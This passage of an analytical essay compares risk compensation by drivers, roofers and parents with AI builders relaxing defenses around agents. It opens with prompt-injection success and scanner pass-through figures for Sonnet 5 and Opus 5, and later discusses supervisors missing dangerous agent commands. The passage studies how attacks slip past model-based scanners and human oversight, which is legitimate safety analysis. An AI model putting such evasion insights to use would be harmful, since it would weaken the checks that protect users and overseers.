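| Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 0.09% | 30% | 19.47%, 15.76% | 81% |

Sonnet 5 was the hardest of these models for the stronger attacker to fool, but when an attack did fool it, the scanner usually missed the attack too. One likely reason is that a robust model already refuses the clumsy attacks, so only the subtle ones are left for the scanner to catch. Another may be that Anthropic's scanners are, according to the company, small detectors trained on the model's own internal activity, so an attack that leaves little trace there could get past both the model and the scanner.

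A builder therefore can't measure a scanner's pass-through rate with one model and assume it holds for another. Multiplying Sonnet 5's attack success rate without the scanner by Opus 5's pass-through rate gives a predicted success rate of 3.9% for the stronger attacker with the scanner on. The actual rate was 15.76%, about four times as high.

This also makes dropping the scanner less harmful. If a builder using Sonnet 5 dropped it, the stronger attacker's successes would rise by only about a quarter. Dropping a network limit would probably do more harm, because it blocks unapproved addresses however convincing the message was. Anthropic's system cards don't include comparable tests of network limits or sandboxes, so the defenses that people most often recommend keeping have no published pass-through rate.

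### When competitors use up the gain

The break-even rule takes the builder's behavior as given, but companies might respond to better safety technology by taking more risk. A 2022 model of AI competition by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe helps explain why. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes the model for general readers. SPT stands for safety-performance tradeoff, the idea that a company can usually get a more capable system by accepting a higher chance of disaster.

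A safety breakthrough makes a system safer at any given level of performance. Companies can keep performance the same and gain the extra safety, or they can increase performance to beat their rivals. If they all increase performance, everyone may face the same risk as before.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Two companies compete for a prize of fixed value, and each picks a level of performance, *p*. Each unit of performance adds *c* to the chance of a disaster that would cost the company everything it won. Its chance of winning is its share of the two companies' total performance, so its expected reward is proportional to

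*p* / (*p* + rival's *p*) × (1 − *c* × *p*)

When each company makes its best choice given the other's choice, *c* × *p* equals one third for any value of *c*. Now suppose that performance cannot exceed 100 and that researchers keep halving the risk per unit.

| Added risk per unit of performance | Performance each company chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67 | 33% |
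| 0.25% | 100 | 25% |
| 0.125% | 100 | 12.5% |

The first halving doesn't make the companies any safer, because they double their performance. The second helps a little, because they reach the limit before they can double it again. After that, every improvement makes them safer. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary and describes the same sequence in the full model, where small safety gains may not reduce risk until companies reach the boundary.

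Careless companies can benefit from safety gains sooner than careful ones. If both companies in the example cared half as much about a disaster, they would start with a performance of 67 and a 67% chance of disaster. The first halving would take them to the limit and cut the risk to 50%. They would still be in more danger than careful companies, but have less room to respond to a safety gain by taking more risk.

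In Trager and colleagues' model, a safety improvement can even leave total risk higher than if nobody had discovered it. For this to happen, the improvement must work at every level of performance, so that it still helps companies that push much further, and the rule that turns performance into a chance of winning must have a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation considers both assumptions restrictive and thinks the result is highly unlikely to apply in practice. Companies can erase the whole safety gain under less special conditions, and are more likely to do so when outsiders bear part of the harm and nobody regulates the companies.

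The model is somewhat optimistic about companies at the boundary because it assumes that safety research doesn't also help them build more capable systems. If it did, the boundary would move outward and give them new room to take risks. In a later, related model from *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), cheaper computing power can also either raise or lower safety, depending on whether performance or safety grows faster with more computing.

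Trager and colleagues wrote about companies that develop AI and disasters far larger than a leaked folder. But a builder whose rival offers an agent that never stops for approval faces similar pressure and a similar boundary. A builder who already runs an agent with no outer defenses has none to remove, so *q* is already 1 and any improvement in the model reduces risk unless the agent also gets more work or wider access. Builders who have good defenses and are free to switch them off have the most to lose from a robustness claim.

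## How much drivers offset safety improvements

Nobody can work out from theory how strongly developers will respond to a more robust model, but researchers have spent fifty years measuring how drivers respond to safer cars. Their estimates of how much of the safety benefit drivers cancel by driving less carefully range from zero to more than 100%. They disagree mainly because the calculation depends on how many people would have died if drivers had not changed their behavior, which nobody can observe.

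### Peltzman's forecast

In 1975, Sam Peltzman found that drivers had offset virtually all the benefit of new safety devices. He used a forecast to estimate what the US death rate would have been without the federal rules of 1966, and compared it with the actual rate. He told Chicago Booth Review that his research assistant "couldn't find any benefit". Elsewhere, in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), Peltzman made the weaker claim that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

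A forecast like this has to be very accurate. Suppose 50,000 people die in a year, and 60,000 would have died without the devices, in line with the engineers' figure of 20%. A forecast that is 17% too low will predict 50,000 deaths, and the devices will appear to have saved no lives.

In a published exchange, *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (Joksch and Peltzman, 1976), Joksch rebuilt the equations behind Peltzman's forecast and found them too unstable to be useful for prediction. He thought Peltzman had chosen some variables arbitrarily and left out important ones. Peltzman's two methods, one following the country over time and the other making comparisons at a single point in time, also gave conflicting results about important factors. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected both the statistics and the theory, finding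 no empirical support for the idea that better-protected drivers hurry to have more time to earn money.

Other economists reran the analysis. Crandall and Graham (1984) found some offsetting but wrote that the engineering benefits "appear to swamp" it (*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*). Garbacz (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offsetting (*A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*).

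These reanalyses make it hard to believe that drivers completely offset the safety improvements, and even Peltzman would now want the work redone. But they can't establish how large the offset was, because they relied on the same kind of forecast as Peltzman did.

### Seat belts and the people they cannot protect

Seat belts don't protect pedestrians and cyclists, so researchers can use deaths among them to detect changes in driving. Deaths inside cars are harder to interpret because they reflect both riskier driving and the belt's protection. Counting crashes would be more direct, but police record minor ones inconsistently.

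Researchers also can't simply compare people who wear seat belts with people who don't. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) found that unbelted drivers on a Detroit freeway followed the car in front more closely than belted drivers did. This is probably because careful people are more likely to wear belts, not because wearing a belt made them careful.

Belt laws offer a better comparison, because they change the habits of people who would not otherwise have buckled up. In *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, Lund and Zador (1984) observed drivers in Newfoundland, Canada, before and after belts became compulsory there, and drivers in Nova Scotia, which had no such law. Belt use rose from 16% to 77% in Newfoundland and barely changed in Nova Scotia. Lund and Zador measured speed, following distance, turns across oncoming traffic and reactions to yellow lights.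 Relative to Nova Scotia, the only change in how people drove in Newfoundland was that they slowed down on four-lane expressways.

Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation "seems to have no merit" as an explanation of changes in deaths and injuries after seat belt laws. That conclusion is too strong, because a roadside observer can't tell whether a driver set out exhausted or would have stayed home in a snowstorm without a belt. Experimental results are also mixed. In 1994, W. Janssen reported that people in an instrumented car drove faster and less carefully when belted.

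The best-known study of deaths is *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003). US states passed belt laws at different times, starting with New York in December 1984. Cohen and Einav followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, allowing for lasting differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year. Most of their belt-use figures came from observers at intersections. "Secondary" laws, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offense, raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. "Primary" laws, which let police stop a driver just for being unbelted, raised it by about 22.

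Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself and used only the changes in belt use that came from seat belt laws. They found that each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, with no statistically significant change in deaths outside cars. Before these adjustments, the data seemed to support Peltzman, because more people died both inside and outside cars where belt use was higher. But people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together without one causing the other. Cohen and Einav think the same bias misled several earlier researchers, including Garbacz, who had found little offsetting in 1985 but reported signs of it in later work on belt use.

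Cohen and Einav found no significant change in deaths among people outside cars, but their estimate is imprecise because only about 5,000 such people died each year, or roughly 100 per state. Converted into lives, their estimate for a primary seat belt law in every state is consistent with anything from an 8% fall to a 24% rise in those deaths (at the 95% confidence level). If drivers had completely canceled their own protection, they would have had about 13% more crashes, which is within that range. Deaths inside cars did fall, so drivers can't have canceled all of it, but we can't tell a moderate offset from none using deaths outside cars alone.

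The study is much more informative about total deaths. Deaths outside cars would have had to rise by about 60% to offset the lives a primary law saved inside them, far more than is consistent with the data.

One result does suggest that drivers compensate. When Cohen and Einav measured the laws' effect in percentage terms, primary laws seemed to increase deaths outside cars by nearly 9%. The increase disappeared when they measured the effect in deaths per mile driven. They called the increase a puzzle and doubted that riskier driving explained it.

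*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Primary laws reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%, depending on the method and period, and the main analysis again showed no clear change in deaths outside them. The effect of secondary laws was smaller and depended on the statistical model.

They also found that deaths inside cars were about 5% lower in the first year after a primary law took effect and nearly 9% lower after four or more years. This is evidence against risk homeostasis, which predicts that deaths would gradually return to their old level unless the laws also lowered the level of risk drivers accept.

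The evidence on upgrades from secondary to primary seat belt laws is less optimistic. Cohen and Einav found that an upgrade raised belt use by about 13 points, which should have cut deaths inside cars by about 8%, but neither they nor Anderson and colleagues found a clear fall. When Anderson and colleagues gave populous states more weight, they found a significant rise in deaths outside cars after upgrades in three of four versions of the analysis. Risk compensation would produce such a rise, but the evidence isn't very strong because it depends on how the states are weighted.

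### Brakes that drivers can feel

Anti-lock brakes are a good test of Rune Elvik's prediction that people compensate more for devices that prevent accidents than for devices that make accidents less severe.

The most famous evidence comes from taxis in Munich. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) tested a prediction from risk homeostasis, that anti-lock brakes would not reduce accidents because they don't change how much risk drivers accept. They followed part of a taxi fleet for three years. About half the cabs had anti-lock brakes, and the rest were identical except for having ordinary brakes. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant.

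Wilde concluded that the drivers had cancelled out the benefit by taking more risks. The brakes may also have helped less in traffic than on a test track. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes. It suggested that many people can't get the full benefit of the brakes even when they know how they work, perhaps because they are physically less able to use them than younger men. A driver who doesn't press the pedal hard enough loses the protection without taking any extra risk.

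*Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) compared the 1991 and 1992 versions of seven General Motors vehicles, which gained anti-lock brakes as standard equipment in 1992. The newer cars were less likely to crash on wet roads, hit a pedestrian or run into the car ahead, but more likely to roll over or be struck by another car. A car that stops sooner is easier for the driver behind to hit, even if its own driver behaves as before. The rollovers are harder to explain that way, and could come from faster driving or from drivers steering too sharply in an emergency now that the wheels still respond during hard braking.

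Researchers who observed driving directly also disagree. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lent six cars with recording equipment to drivers for two months each, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. The brakes made no significant difference to how they drove. In another study, NHTSA measured the speeds of passing cars in Ohio, used their license plates to identify which had anti-lock brakes, and again found no difference on wet or dry roads. Each study partly makes up for the other's weakness. The borrowers knew they were being recorded. The Ohio drivers didn't, but those with anti-lock brakes had bought different cars from those without, perhaps because they were different kinds of people.

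Taxi drivers may react more strongly than other drivers because they drive all day and save money when they save time. A review by Smiley reported that taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the car in front more closely. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) examined taxi drivers' responses to both devices, starting from the premise that researchers knew little about which features of a safety measure lead people to adapt.

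Drivers don't feel an airbag's effect until they crash. Even so, some early studies found that injury claims rose after a car model gained airbags, and that drivers with airbags were more often at fault in fatal crashes with other vehicles. Harless and Hoffer pointed out in 2003 that risky drivers might have chosen cars with airbags. They also questioned whether rental cars had distorted the injury claim figures.

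In *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996 to separate the effects of safety devices from drivers' choice of car. During that time, 271 switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. Safety-conscious people were more likely to buy cars with these devices, contrary to the suspicion that risky drivers would be. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and Winston and colleagues inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety "for speedier trips".

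The data hardly support that inference. The sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse, and Winston and colleagues had no measurements of anyone's speed. Their best estimate, in a footnote, was that airbags reduced the chance of such an injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25%, which gives a 95% confidence interval from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase. NHTSA's engineers had predicted that early airbags would reduce injuries by 20%, and measured against that prediction, drivers offset none of the benefit. Winston and colleagues instead used a prediction of up to 40%, which implies that drivers offset up to half of it. They acknowledged that they could not rule out a partial or even complete offset, but their results are also consistent with no offset.

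Elvik's prediction has some support. Drivers probably did not fully offset the benefits of belts and airbags, while anti-lock brakes helped less than expected in Munich. But the brakes could have fallen short for mechanical reasons, and neither NHTSA study found that people drove differently with them. Peltzman's result fits the prediction badly, since most of the devices he studied only reduced the harm from crashes.

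### What crash records leave out

Maheshri and Winston, who helped conduct the Washington study, now think that most research on road safety can't establish cause and effect. Much of their criticism in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (2026) is of studies based on police reports, which include only people who crashed. The chance of dying on a trip is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance that the crash is fatal. Police reports can show only how a safety device affects the chance that a crash is fatal, but a device that makes people feel safe may also make crashes more likely.

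Suppose unbelted drivers crash 100 times in a million trips and die in 2% of those crashes, so two people die. Belts halve the chance of death in a crash, but belted drivers take more risks and crash 150 times, so 1.5 people die. A researcher with perfect police records of these crashes would report that belts cut the risk of death by 50%, but the risk per trip fell by only 25%.

Maheshri and Winston similarly object that crash tests show what a seat belt could do if behavior stayed the same, since a dummy can't respond to the belt by driving faster. They also doubt that statistical corrections can fix studies of individual drivers. Such corrections need a factor that affects whether a person has the safety device but is unrelated to how much risk that person likes to take, and they think such a factor is almost impossible to find.

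This counts against Maheshri and Winston's earlier Washington study, which relied on insurance discounts and on whether drivers had previously owned a car with the same device. Someone who has already bought one car with airbags is probably more cautious than average. Maheshri and Winston still cite the study as showing that drivers appeared to offset the benefits of airbags and anti-lock brakes.

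The critics accept the state-level studies of belt laws, because these count everyone on the road, including the many who never crash. Their critique therefore doesn't undermine the finding that belt laws save lives, or the evidence that drivers don't completely offset the benefit. They also think well of their own recent study of driver-assistance features, which relied on the features reaching different versions of the same car at different times. The critique applies less to the Munich taxi study, which counted accidents across a fleet instead of starting from a list of crashes. But that study can't show whether drivers' behavior or the brakes themselves caused the poor result.

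Maheshri and Winston also argue that estimates that ignore driver behavior have greatly exaggerated the benefits of seat belts. Crash tests and police data suggest that belts cut deaths by roughly 40% to 60%, while the state-level studies find reductions of around 10% or less. Maheshri and Winston concede that the studies measure different things, but don't think this can explain such a large gap.

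Most of it can be explained that way. The higher figures describe what happens to a person who puts on a belt, while the lower ones describe what happens to a whole state when a law persuades about a fifth of its drivers to wear one. If belts cut a wearer's risk of death by 45% and a primary law raises belt use from 31%, the average before the laws, to 53%, deaths inside cars should fall by

45% × 22% / (1 − 45% × 31%) ≈ 11.5%

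Anderson and colleagues found reductions of 5% to 9%. A gap remains, but it is much smaller than the one between 45% and 10%.

Maheshri and Winston note that US seat belt use rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. They say it is hard to think of other changes that could have hidden a larger benefit from belts, but the spread of smartphones is one obvious candidate.

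### Is the offset usually under half?

Vrolix's 2006 review for Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, a Belgian road-safety research center, concluded that changes in drivers' behavior usually shrink the benefit of a safety improvement without eliminating it. The review is the usual source for the common claim that drivers offset less than half the expected benefit, but its conclusion doesn't by itself put the figure below half. The table compares what engineers would have predicted with what researchers found. For belt laws, the predictions use the formula above.

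| Safety measure | Expected benefit | Benefit found | Implied offset share |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rules of 1966 (Peltzman) | 17% fewer deaths | About none | About 100% |
| Primary belt laws, data to 1997 | 11.5% fewer deaths in cars | 5.4% | 53% |
| Primary belt laws, data to 2019 | 11.5% fewer deaths in cars | 9.1% | 21% |
| Secondary belt laws, data to 2019 | 5.8% fewer deaths in cars | 3.8% | 34% |
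| Airbags, Washington State | 20% to 40% fewer injuries | 20%, very uncertain | 0% to 50% |
| Anti-lock brakes, Munich taxis | Fewer accidents | Slightly more accidents | Over 100% |

"Under half" is therefore a reasonable summary for belts. The figures for belt laws probably overstate how much drivers compensated, because other things also reduce the benefit. The most reckless drivers are the last to buckle up, so the people a law persuades tend to have less to gain. Observers also count belt use in daylight and may miss people who don't buckle up at night. However, the figures leave out any harm to pedestrians and have wide margins of error.

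For other devices, the summary is closer to a guess. The airbag estimate is too imprecise to give a figure, and the Munich result would imply an offset well above half if driver behavior explained all of it. No single offset share seems to apply to every safety device, and a review that averages across devices can't show which kind a new one resembles.

### From drivers to builders

The method may be more useful for AI than the percentages. Researchers could track a harm that, like pedestrian deaths in the driving studies, the safety improvement doesn't directly prevent. For better resistance to prompt injection, a good candidate is an agent's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong database. If these became more common after builders adopted a more robust model, that would suggest the builders had become less careful. Researchers would have to adjust for how much work the agents did and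 for any improvement in the model's general reliability.

Comparing companies that use a robust model with those that don't could also mislead, because security-conscious companies may be the first to choose one, just as safety-conscious drivers were the first to buy airbags in Washington. Their agents might then have fewer incidents than other companies' agents even if every company using the robust model had dropped a defense. Seat belt laws avoided this problem by requiring reluctant drivers to buckle up, but nobody requires developers to use a particular model. Some developers will choose a robust model because they want to do something risky with it, and the evidence from belt laws is of little use in predicting their behavior.

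The percentages by which drivers offset safety improvements are harder to apply to AI developers, partly because a driver's other protections stay in place. Someone who trusts a seat belt may drive five miles an hour faster, but the car still has its brakes and padded instrument panel. A developer who trusts a model can remove the sandbox in an afternoon. That is why the offset for the browser agent in the earlier calculation could reach thousands of percent, while even pessimistic estimates for drivers are around 100%.

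Drivers can also be hurt in their own crashes, which limits how much extra risk they will accept, even if they care little about pedestrians. Developers whose agents handle customers' files bear less of the harm themselves, so they could offset more of a safety improvement than drivers do. Developers who run agents on their own computers risk their own files, so they are more like drivers.

A wet bend doesn't become more dangerous because people start wearing seat belts, and the benefits of primary belt laws lasted for years. Attackers, however, can respond to what builders do. If many companies removed their network limits, a trick that made agents upload files would succeed more often and earn more money, so criminals would have more reason to develop one. A builder could correctly calculate that dropping a defense was safe at today's attack success rate and still be wrong a few months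 later, even without taking any further risk.

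## How workers and users of automation respond to protection

Most road safety researchers infer how people drove from crashes and deaths. In a laboratory, researchers can change the protection and observe behavior directly. One team did this with roofing work, where the temptation to rely on protection is easy to see.

### Shingling a roof indoors

Sogand Hasanzadeh, then a doctoral student at Virginia Tech, published the experiment in 2020 with the engineer Jesus de la Garza and the psychologist E. Scott Geller. They placed a section of real roof, sloped at 27 degrees, on the floor of a virtual-reality room. Participants wore 3D glasses and seemed to be about 20 feet above a suburban street of two-story houses, with simulated wind and sound. They installed asphalt shingles on the roof.

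Purdue University's *With so much safety training, hazard abatement and personal protective equipment* describes the 33 participants as students with at least a year of construction experience. They wore hard hats, gloves and knee pads at all three levels of protection. The lowest level had nothing to stop a fall, the next added a fall-arrest system, which catches a worker who has already fallen, and the highest also added a guardrail. *Presence, Mixed Reality, and Risk-Taking Behavior* (Hasanzadeh, Polys and de la Garza, 2020) reports that each participant worked at all three levels, so the researchers could compare each person's behavior across levels. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor any one level.

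Sensors on the head and ankles tracked participants' position and movement, and wearable devices recorded physical signs of stress. With more protection, participants stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it and spent more time exposed to a fall. De la Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh report in *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* that risk-taking rose "by as much as 55%", which is the top of the range, so the typical increase was smaller.

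Hasanzadeh's thesis, *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies* (Mohammadhasanzadeh, 2020), adds that protected participants were less stressed and had more near misses. They also reacted more strongly to the guardrail than to the fall-arrest system alone. This fits Rune Elvik's prediction that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents. But participants with the guardrail also had the fall-arrest system, so they may have been responding to the amount of protection rather than its type.

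The roof was virtual, so participants could not really fall. Maheshri and Winston argue that experiments without physical or financial danger cannot show how people trade safety for other things, because participants lose nothing by being reckless. That seems too strong here, since a guardrail should not have changed where participants stood if the virtual drop had meant nothing to them. Still, the 55% may not carry over to a real roof, where fear might keep people away from the edge whatever the protection. Participants also saw the equipment change between rounds, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected.

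De la Garza explains the result with the risk thermostat, the idea that people tend to return to "the target level of risk that makes them comfortable". The experiment supports only the weaker theory of risk compensation. To support homeostasis, the team would have had to show that the total risk of injury was the same at all three levels, but they measured behavior instead.

### Closer to the edge, behind a guardrail

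A roofer who takes more risks behind a guardrail may still be much safer than a careful roofer without one. Suppose the protection would prevent a share *s* of injuries if nobody changed their behavior, but people respond by taking 55% more risk, and potential injuries rise in proportion. Injuries are then 1.55 × (1 − *s*) times their original number, and the offset share, the fraction of the expected reduction lost to the extra risk, is 0.55 × (1 − *s*) / *s*.

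| Injuries prevented if behavior stays the same | Injuries after the change in behavior, compared with before | Offset share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% | 6% |
| 50% | 78% | 55% |
| 35% | 101% | 102% |
| 20% | 124% | 220% |

Even with the largest reported increase in risk-taking, workers are still safer overall if the protection would otherwise have prevented more than about 35% of injuries. A sturdy guardrail probably prevents well over that share. However, danger might rise faster than risk-taking when workers lean over the edge, which would raise the break-even point. Mohammadhasanzadeh writes that the findings do not necessarily mean the equipment is ineffective.

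Participants also took some of the extra risk to get more work done. *Productivity-Safety Model* (2020), a second paper on the simulated roof, set out to test the construction researcher Jimmie Hinze's "distractions theory", which holds that workers who don't have to worry about a hazard can concentrate on the job and so become both faster and safer. The paper instead concludes that participants felt invulnerable because of a mixture of lower perceived risk and the wish to get more done. That may be right, but a guardrail is partly there to let people work near the edge. As with Peltzman's drivers, a count of risky movements leaves out the work that people finished by making them.

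In the simulated roofing experiment, the researchers decided what equipment everyone had, and participants could only change how they moved. They could not unclip a harness after seeing a new guardrail, which would be more like a developer switching off a sandbox after reading that a model is robust. Their behavior is therefore better evidence about developers who give a protected agent more to do than about developers who remove its protections.

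### Which workers compensate

Mohammadhasanzadeh found that people with a high tolerance for risk and sensation seekers, who enjoy intense or novel experiences, were the most likely to compensate. In *How May Risk Tolerance, Cognitive Appraisal, and Outcome Expectancy Motivate Risk-Taking Behavior?*, Hasanzadeh and de la Garza (2020) similarly report that risk-tolerant participants took more risks even with all the equipment in place. This doesn't by itself show that they reacted more strongly to the equipment, since they would presumably take more risks than others without it too. Dividing the 33 participants by personality also leaves small groups.

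The evidence about professional roofers comes from questionnaires. *Risk-compensation behaviors on construction sites* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 88 roof tilers in New South Wales, Australia, and linked a tendency toward risk compensation to optimism, habit and a belief in one's own control over events. Work experience, education and past accidents affected the tendency indirectly, by influencing these attitudes. An earlier survey at three Australian building sites found the tendency strongest among workers who had more experience or education, or who had never been injured at work.

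*Risk compensation in construction workers activities*, a case study of one Sydney site, added direct observation and also concluded that workers compensate, with the amount depending on their experience and injury history. If experience increases compensation, an experiment on students with a year of construction work would understate how much professionals compensate. The finding about injuries resembles Johann Rehberger's worry that AI companies grow careless when nothing goes wrong.

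None of these studies followed workers long enough to see who was injured.

### What injury records show

Hasanzadeh and her co-authors suggest that compensation could explain why construction injuries have stayed high despite better protection. They studied roofing because fatal falls in US construction rose between 2011 and 2015. But the industry was recovering from a recession in those years, and more people were on roofs. Without knowing the hours worked, nobody can tell from a count of deaths whether the work became more dangerous.

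In *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (1979) modeled how employers and workers respond to the fines that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) imposes for unsafe conditions. Higher expected fines lead employers to invest more in safety, and workers then take fewer precautions, much as Peltzman's driver speeds up. Despite this compensation, low and moderate fines still make work safer overall in the model, and only very severe fines might make it more dangerous.

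This was hard to measure in real workplaces. Several early studies found no statistically significant effect of OSHA on national injury rates. In *The Impact of Occupational Safety and Health Regulation, 1973-1983*, Viscusi reexamined the question using manufacturing data and found somewhat more encouraging results. OSHA seemed to modestly reduce injuries and illnesses serious enough to cause lost workdays, but the effect was not consistent across other measures of risk.

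Injury rates may have been disappointing because fines were too low to give employers much reason to invest in safety, as Viscusi suggested in 1979, rather than because careless workers offset the benefit of safety rules. If employers changed little, workers had little to compensate for. Researchers who studied seat belt laws could check how many people had buckled up, so they knew roughly what benefit to expect. Without a similar figure for workplaces, researchers can't calculate how much of the expected benefit workers' behavior offset. Industry-wide figures also can't show how a harness or guardrail changes the injury rate of the people who use it.

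### Medicine bottles within reach

Viscusi's most famous example is the child-resistant cap, which US regulators began to require on aspirin and some other medicines in 1972. He found no significant effect on the rate of aspirin poisoning, though one would expect fewer poisonings if parents stored the bottles as carefully as before. The trend in children swallowing painkillers in general turned upward after 1972. Viscusi attributed both results to parents becoming less careful, and called this the "lulling effect".

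He described two ways a cap could fail. Some parents might leave it off because it was hard to open, and others might leave the bottle within a child's reach because they believed it was "childproof". Only the second is risk compensation. Parents who leave the cap off are more like a developer who disables permission prompts out of irritation, and an easier cap would help them more than a warning.

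The lulling effect also goes further than the other theories by predicting harm from products that lack the protection. Parents who got used to leaving aspirin on the counter seem to have left out other medicines too, including ones without the new caps. A developer could similarly form relaxed habits with a robust model and keep them after switching to one that attackers can fool many times more often. An evaluation that followed only the robust model would miss this harm.

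Viscusi inferred the change in parents' habits from poisoning rates, though, and other things could have raised those rates. If families were buying more of the painkillers that the rule did not cover, more children would have swallowed them even without any change in parents' habits.

Records of deaths look much better for the caps. Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), estimated that child-resistant packaging saved about 460 children under five between 1974 and 1992, according to Packaging World's *CR packaging matters*. This was 45% of the deaths he would have expected without it, implying about 560 deaths instead of 1,020. CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* puts the total for aspirin and oral prescription medicines at about 700 lives saved. CPSC staff allowed for changes in medicine use and for the general decline in accidental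 deaths among children.

These figures have the same weakness as Peltzman's, because they depend on a forecast of how many children would have died without the rule. CPSC also had an interest in the answer. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, looked at the agency's record as a whole and found no clear evidence that its actions had made products safer. He concluded that any benefit was too small to estimate reliably.

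The two accounts of the caps may conflict less than they seem to, because Viscusi counted poisonings and Rodgers counted deaths. My guess is that a cap that slows a child down could mean fewer tablets swallowed each time, and so fewer deaths, even if the number of incidents hardly changed. The difference between the number of incidents and their severity also matters for AI agents. A lighter sandbox might make each successful injection more harmful, or a stricter one less harmful, without changing how many succeed. A count of incidents would not show either change.

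Rodgers also recommended storing medicines safely because child-resistant does not mean childproof. Cherny's claim about Opus 5 needs much the same footnote.

### Precautions that encourage other precautions

People who adopt one precaution sometimes become more careful in other ways. De la Garza and colleagues describe research on pizza-delivery drivers in which Geller took part. Drivers at one store helped set a goal of stopping completely at intersections at least 80% of the time, while managers at another store imposed the same goal. Both groups met it. The drivers who had helped set the goal also began using turn signals and seat belts more, though nobody had asked them to.

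A study from early in the COVID-19 pandemic found that people who voluntarily wore masks outdoors kept farther from others than people without masks did, which is the opposite of what risk compensation would predict.

De la Garza and colleagues think the feeling of choice made the difference, and that people who resent a rule may flout it deliberately. The mask study is weak support for this, because caution probably led people both to wear masks and to keep their distance. The comparison between pizza stores is better evidence because both groups had the same target, although two stores can differ in many ways besides how they set goals. If the idea is right, companies that require a sandbox may benefit less from it than companies whose engineers choose to use one. But some builders choose a robust model because they want to let an agent do more, rather than out of caution.

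### Cars that partly drive themselves

Unlike roofers and parents, who protect themselves or their families while doing something else, a person supervising an AI agent has to watch a machine that is usually right and step in when it is wrong. Drivers of partly automated cars do this too. The car steers within its lane and controls its speed, and the driver has to notice when it makes a mistake.

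In 2020 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reported on a trial with MIT's AgeLab. Twenty volunteers drove cars with driver-assistance features for a month. By the end, those whose car could both steer and control its speed were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking their hands off the wheel or using a phone.

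Maheshri and Winston distrust studies that put cameras in cars. People drive differently when they know someone is watching, and those who agree to be filmed may not be typical drivers. The camera could also produce a misleading decline in attention if volunteers are especially careful in the first week and forget they are being filmed by the fourth. Comparing assisted and unassisted driving by the same people over the same weeks helps to rule this out, but 20 drivers are too few for a very precise comparison.

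Less attention need not mean more crashes. Maheshri and Winston regard their 2025 study with Yu as credible evidence that even low levels of automation can reduce accidents and deaths. This could be true even if drivers pay less attention, because the car may prevent more crashes than the driver's inattention causes. The effect may also depend on which features a car has. Automatic emergency braking acts only when a collision is close, so the driver still drives and does not need to supervise it, whereas lane centering steers the car while the driver supervises. The Insurance Institute has found that emergency braking prevents many rear-end crashes, but by 2024 it had found little evidence that systems combining lane centering with speed control prevent crashes.

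An automatic action check is like emergency braking, while an agent that needs a person to approve its commands is more like lane centering. How much harm fading attention does depends on how good the supervision was to begin with. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and an alert supervisor misses 5% of them, so 5 do harm. If a better system makes only 20, but the supervisor grows bored and misses 30%, 6 do harm. The supervisor's inattention has cancelled out a fivefold improvement, though nobody decided to take a risk. Now suppose the supervisor is like the testers in Anthropic's approval trial, who missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% later on. Fading attention then raises harm by only about a seventh, because the supervisor was catching so little at the start, and a fivefold improvement in the system would easily outweigh that increase.

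### Taking a risk and losing track of one

The timing of the changes suggests that the roofing experiment and the driving trial show different effects, though they look similar. The roofers' behavior changed when the equipment did, within a single experiment, while the drivers' attention declined over weeks in the same car. The drivers may also have been learning what the system could handle and relaxing on purpose, so their decline probably combines deliberate relaxation with an unintended loss of attention. Personality doesn't clearly separate the two either, because construction researchers have linked inattention at work to a tendency to get bored easily, which is one component of sensation seeking.

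The difference matters most when someone tries to fix the problem. A roofer who learns that the guardrail is loose can step back immediately. When people are taking a calculated risk, it can help to give them accurate information about the protection or make them bear more of the loss. A bored driver may already know that the car makes mistakes, so another reminder will probably do little. It makes more sense to reduce the amount of watching or have the system check that the driver is still paying attention.

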